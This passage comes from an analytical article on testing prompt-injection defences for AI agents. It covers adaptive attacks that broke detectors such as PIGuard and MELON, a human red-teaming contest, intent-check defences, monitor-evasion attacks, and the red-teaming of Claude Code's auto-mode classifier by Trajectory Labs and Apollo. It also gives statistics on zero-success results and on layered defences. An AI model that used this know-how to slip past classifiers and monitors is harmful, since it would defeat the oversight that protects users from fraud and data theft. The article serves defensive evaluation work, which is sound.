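| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

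PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro but failed in most cases once the attacker could adapt. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who tested only with that attack would have concluded the model needed no protection.

The other defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search raised it to 96%. The jailbreak attacks succeeded in at least 96% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers.

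MELON was designed on the assumption that the attacker wouldn't know about its second run. With the Llama 3.3 70B model, the search succeeded in 95% of cases with that knowledge and in 76% without it, so keeping the second run secret offered little protection.

Some defences slowed the attacker down. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. The extra queries could deter a casual attacker, but PIGuard also cut the agent's utility almost in half.

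### People against software

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Each challenge consisted of one AgentDojo task and one attack goal. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise their attack text and resubmit it. The organisers didn't tell them which challenges had defences. Every challenge eventually had at least one successful attack.

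The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. The participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the software. Of the three people who attempted every scenario, only one beat the search, breaking 75%.

The success rate per submission is a poor measure of a defence in such a contest. On one Slack challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 9.3% without Prompt Guard and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who entered each challenge and how much they had already practised. With MELON, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 11.1% without it. Even so, participants found 69 successful attacks on MELON across the models tested.

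Zhan, Fang and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in agents. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they bypassed eight defences, with an attack success rate above 50% against each.

None of the 12 defences in the later study is an action checker, a limit on sites or a rule about addresses. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems, whose fixed plans would defeat the attacks in most of the chosen scenarios. They suggest testing such systems on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads. The models in the study are more than a year old.

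### Adaptive tests of intent checks

He and colleagues suggest that most of these defences failed because they judge whether some text looks or behaves like an injection, and the attacker controls that text. The user's request stays the same however the attacker rewords the injection, so a defence should check whether the agent's next action follows from the request.

The RETA defence trains the agent to check, in its own reasoning, whether its actions fit the user's task. First, an attacking model learns to hijack the undefended agent, with extra reward for finding new kinds of attack. The agent then trains on the successful attacks and is rewarded for resisting them, finishing the user's task, and reasoning about whether its actions fit that task.

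He and colleagues tested RETA with six adaptive attack methods on two small models. The average attack success rate was 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 32.1% and 14.2% without a defence. The most successful method worked in three of 40 cases (7.5%), a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval extends to about 20%.

The researchers also tested seven existing defences on Qwen3-4B. The strongest fixed attack against each defence succeeded in 21.7% of cases on average, and the strongest adaptive attack in 41.8%. Part of this increase may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks ran on a subset of 40 that the researchers describe as vulnerable.

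Attacks described as "adaptive" vary widely in strength. MetaSecAlign failed in 96% of cases against Nasr and colleagues' search, but let through an average of 12.5% and 5.0% of the adaptive attacks on the two models He and colleagues used. The studies used different models and calculated their rates differently, but a defence with a low attack success rate may still have faced weak attacks.

An attacker who tries to evade an intent check may have to weaken the attack. *AlignSentinel* (2026) presents a detector that distinguishes instructions that conflict with the agent's task from those that fit it. When its developers optimised attacks against it on three models, its miss rate rose from zero to 5–8%. But the changes apparently also weakened the attacks, as the share that could hijack the model fell from 41–49% to 17–20%. The detector also wrongly flagged 3–15% of harmless inputs, which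 would be too many for an agent that reads hundreds of pages.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes the same trade-off for attacks through tool descriptions. Its defence, Tool-Guard, checks whether an action fits the task without showing the checking model the suspicious description. In the developers' own tests on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, attacks with new wording never succeeded and automatically optimised ones rarely did. Agent-Sentry's intent check was also isolated from planted text but let through nearly a fifth of attacks, so isolation alone doesn't make a checker accurate.

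*Agent-as-a-Proxy* (2026) presents attacks designed to get past monitors that read more of the agent's work, including Meta's AlignmentCheck. NVIDIA's IntentGuard did better in its developers' own adaptive tests, where about one attack in ten succeeded.

Attackers can't get around fixed rules by rewording the planted text, because ordinary code enforces them. They have to find something harmful that the rules permit. Ayush Paul did this with Anthropic's address rule by getting Claude to leak data through its choice of permitted links. A test of site limits or address rules should therefore let attackers change the websites and the order of events, as well as the planted text.

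### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against indirect prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios 10 times and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm to a real user, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

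The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages Anthropic reported. The second row is based on the assumption that the published average covers the same three Claude models as the first row.

| Agent and setting | Attack success rate | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| The same models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160 |
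| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The result is good evidence that the newer Claude models resist this set of attacks. It provides very little evidence of what auto mode's classifier adds, because the models resisted all but two attacks without it. Even a safeguard that stopped only half of the successful attacks would have a 25% chance of stopping both. Auto mode also includes the probe that scans tool results, so the test couldn't have separated the classifier's effect from the probe's.

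The OpenAI results are more informative about action checkers. With auto-review, in which a model reviews proposed actions, 95 fewer attacks succeeded than with full access, a reduction of about 69%. A checker can therefore prevent many attacks when the agent is easier to hijack, though many still succeeded in this test.

Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then used them unchanged on the models and safeguards in the table, so this was not an adaptive test of them. The choice of model also limits the comparison between the companies. The attacks might transfer best to other Claude models, which would make Anthropic's result more impressive, but Anthropic may also have corrected Opus 4.7's weaknesses in its successors.

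Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI's models did worse on tasks that involved using a browser through screenshots than on text-based tasks. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and that version might have scored differently.

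Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation.

### How much a zero can rule out

If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a rough upper limit on the true success rate. For 720 attempts, the limit is about 0.4%. A higher true rate would probably have produced at least one success.

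The attempts were probably not independent, though. Ten runs of one scenario use the same attack on the same task, and a model that resists it once is likely to resist it again. If the attack in each scenario either always succeeded or always failed, nine of the ten runs would add no information. The effective sample would then be 72 scenarios, and the upper bound would be about 4%.

The number of independent attempts may lie between these extremes. It is approximately 720 / (1 + 9ρ), where ρ is a correlation from 0 to 1 that measures how similar runs of the same scenario are.

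| Correlation within a scenario | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Results with no successes can't show which row is right. The GPT-5.6 Sol results would help if Trajectory Labs published them by scenario, because the 42 successes in Auto-review mode could come from 42 scenarios that each succeeded once or from five that succeeded almost every time. A tester with a budget of 720 runs would learn more about the range of possible attacks by running 720 scenarios once each than by running 72 scenarios ten times each.

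A test with no successful attacks can look even more convincing than this one and still be narrow. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an agent running Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. None of about 6,000 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05%. But they all targeted one secret and one agent, which had been instructed in its prompt never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. The challenge doesn't show what would have happened if the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in those emails.

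These bounds apply only to attacks similar to those tested. In August 2026, Johann Rehberger reported an attack that succeeded in 60% to 80% of a few runs against auto mode, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result of zero, but it shows that those scenarios didn't cover every serious attack. Even with so few runs, three successes in five would give a 95% confidence interval with a lower limit of about 15%, far above any bound in the table.

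In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection. Anthropic replied to Rehberger that the classifier is a best-effort safeguard, and that the real security boundary comes from isolating the agent's computer and restricting its network access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar caution about the company's own alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

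### Finding failures, fixing them and testing again

A test is more useful if developers can learn from it without spoiling the next one. Anthropic ran such a test with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode's classifier blocked them. The attacks covered data exfiltration, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures.

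Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and kept another set secret. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on the secret attacks. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but let through about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

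The secret set matters most because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to those attacks. If the classifier originally missed 12% of them too, then after the changes it would still miss about 6% and newly miss about 2%, for a total of nearly 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen.

The pilot tested whether the classifier recognised harmful actions, not whether a web page could make the agent propose them. Anthropic warns that the attacks were deliberately difficult, so the 7% miss rate doesn't describe ordinary use. It gives no false positive rate for the improved classifier, and some of the gain could have come from stricter blocking.

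Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a choice that such a test can't settle by itself, which is whether a checker should block an agent's risky addition to a program immediately or only when the agent tries to run or publish it. Blocking early may stop harmless work, while waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent the harm. Apollo expects to repeat such tests when a developer releases a new monitor or more capable models increase the risk.

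### Many attempts by one attacker

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For 100 attempts at 1% each, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, the 63% mentioned earlier. At 0.09%, the average for the Claude models without auto mode, the chance would be about 9% after 100 attempts and 59% after 1,000.

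Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, reported by The Decoder, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Some cases are probably much harder than others, so repeated attempts on the hard ones add few successes.

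The technology news site VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. No attack succeeded in a coding environment.

Cases that are hard to attack offer little protection if the attacker can choose an easier one. Someone who finds that an injection works well on hotel bookings can ignore every other task. An attacker who learns from each failure may also do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first.

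The attacker can also target many people once each. If 10,000 agents read a planted review and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, an average of 100 will obey. Correlation between the agents' responses doesn't change this average, but it can make the actual number vary more. If all the agents run on the same model, the review might hijack almost none of them one week and thousands after a small change in wording.

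### Scores for recent models

Models have become much harder to hijack since Nasr and colleagues' study. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate in Gray Swan's general injection test was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, which is strong evidence of progress, though the upper bound on its failure rate is still 2.3% if the scenarios are independent.

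GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate varied widely with the type of test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Failure rates were higher when attacks came through tools and external content. In the Trajectory Labs test, the same model with full access failed in 19% of attempts. Only the tests with tools are much use for judging an agent that reads the web.

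Companies also test different things. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic used a benchmark from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, an adaptive attack tool called Shade, and its own browser test. OpenAI used an internal test of connected services for GPT-5.5. A buyer can't rank the two companies' models by comparing these scores.

Independent researchers have reported much worse results on a different kind of task. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, describes a test by Singh, Yang and Chen that gave coding agents malicious issues (requests for changes to a software project). Of these, 66.5% got past every safeguard in Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, and the rate was highest for Codex Desktop, at 79.2%. The agent software around the models rejected none of them.

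The type of task helps explain the difference from the Trajectory Labs result. As with the to-do email, an agent that works through a project's issues has permission to do what they say, so the malicious request is the task itself. A developer whose agent handles such requests should test it on that kind of task, even if its model scores near-perfectly on other tests.

### Combining imperfect layers

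Developers often reason that if one defence misses 10% of attacks and a second also misses 10%, the two together miss only 1%. This is true only if their failures are independent. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose 1,000 attacks reach a content screen that misses 100 of them. If the action checker behind it misses 10% of those 100, 10 attacks get through, or 1% of the total. But the attacks that got past the screen may be unusually plausible. If the checker misses half of them, 50 get through, and if the two layers have exactly the same weaknesses, all 100 do. The combined miss rate can therefore be anywhere from zero to 10%, even though each layer's own miss rate stays the same.

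Anthropic's human testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but only 5% of those that auto mode had missed.

Adaptive attackers make this problem worse because they look for attacks that fool every layer at once. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked when several detectors protected the same model. Detectors trained on similar examples are likely to share weaknesses, so adding a second one may achieve little.

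Layers of different types are less likely to fail together. A persuasive hotel review might get past both a screen and an action checker, but a network filter would still block unknown servers, regardless of the review's wording. The attacker would be limited to harms that need only permitted sites, such as the rigged comparison.

Developers should let attackers adapt to the whole system and record which layer stops each attempt. They can then repeat the test with one layer switched off at a time, letting attackers adapt to the remaining defences. The change in the attackers' success rate shows what each layer adds. The test should also include harmless tasks, because each layer can add false positives. Two layers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless tool calls will together block between 1% and 2%.
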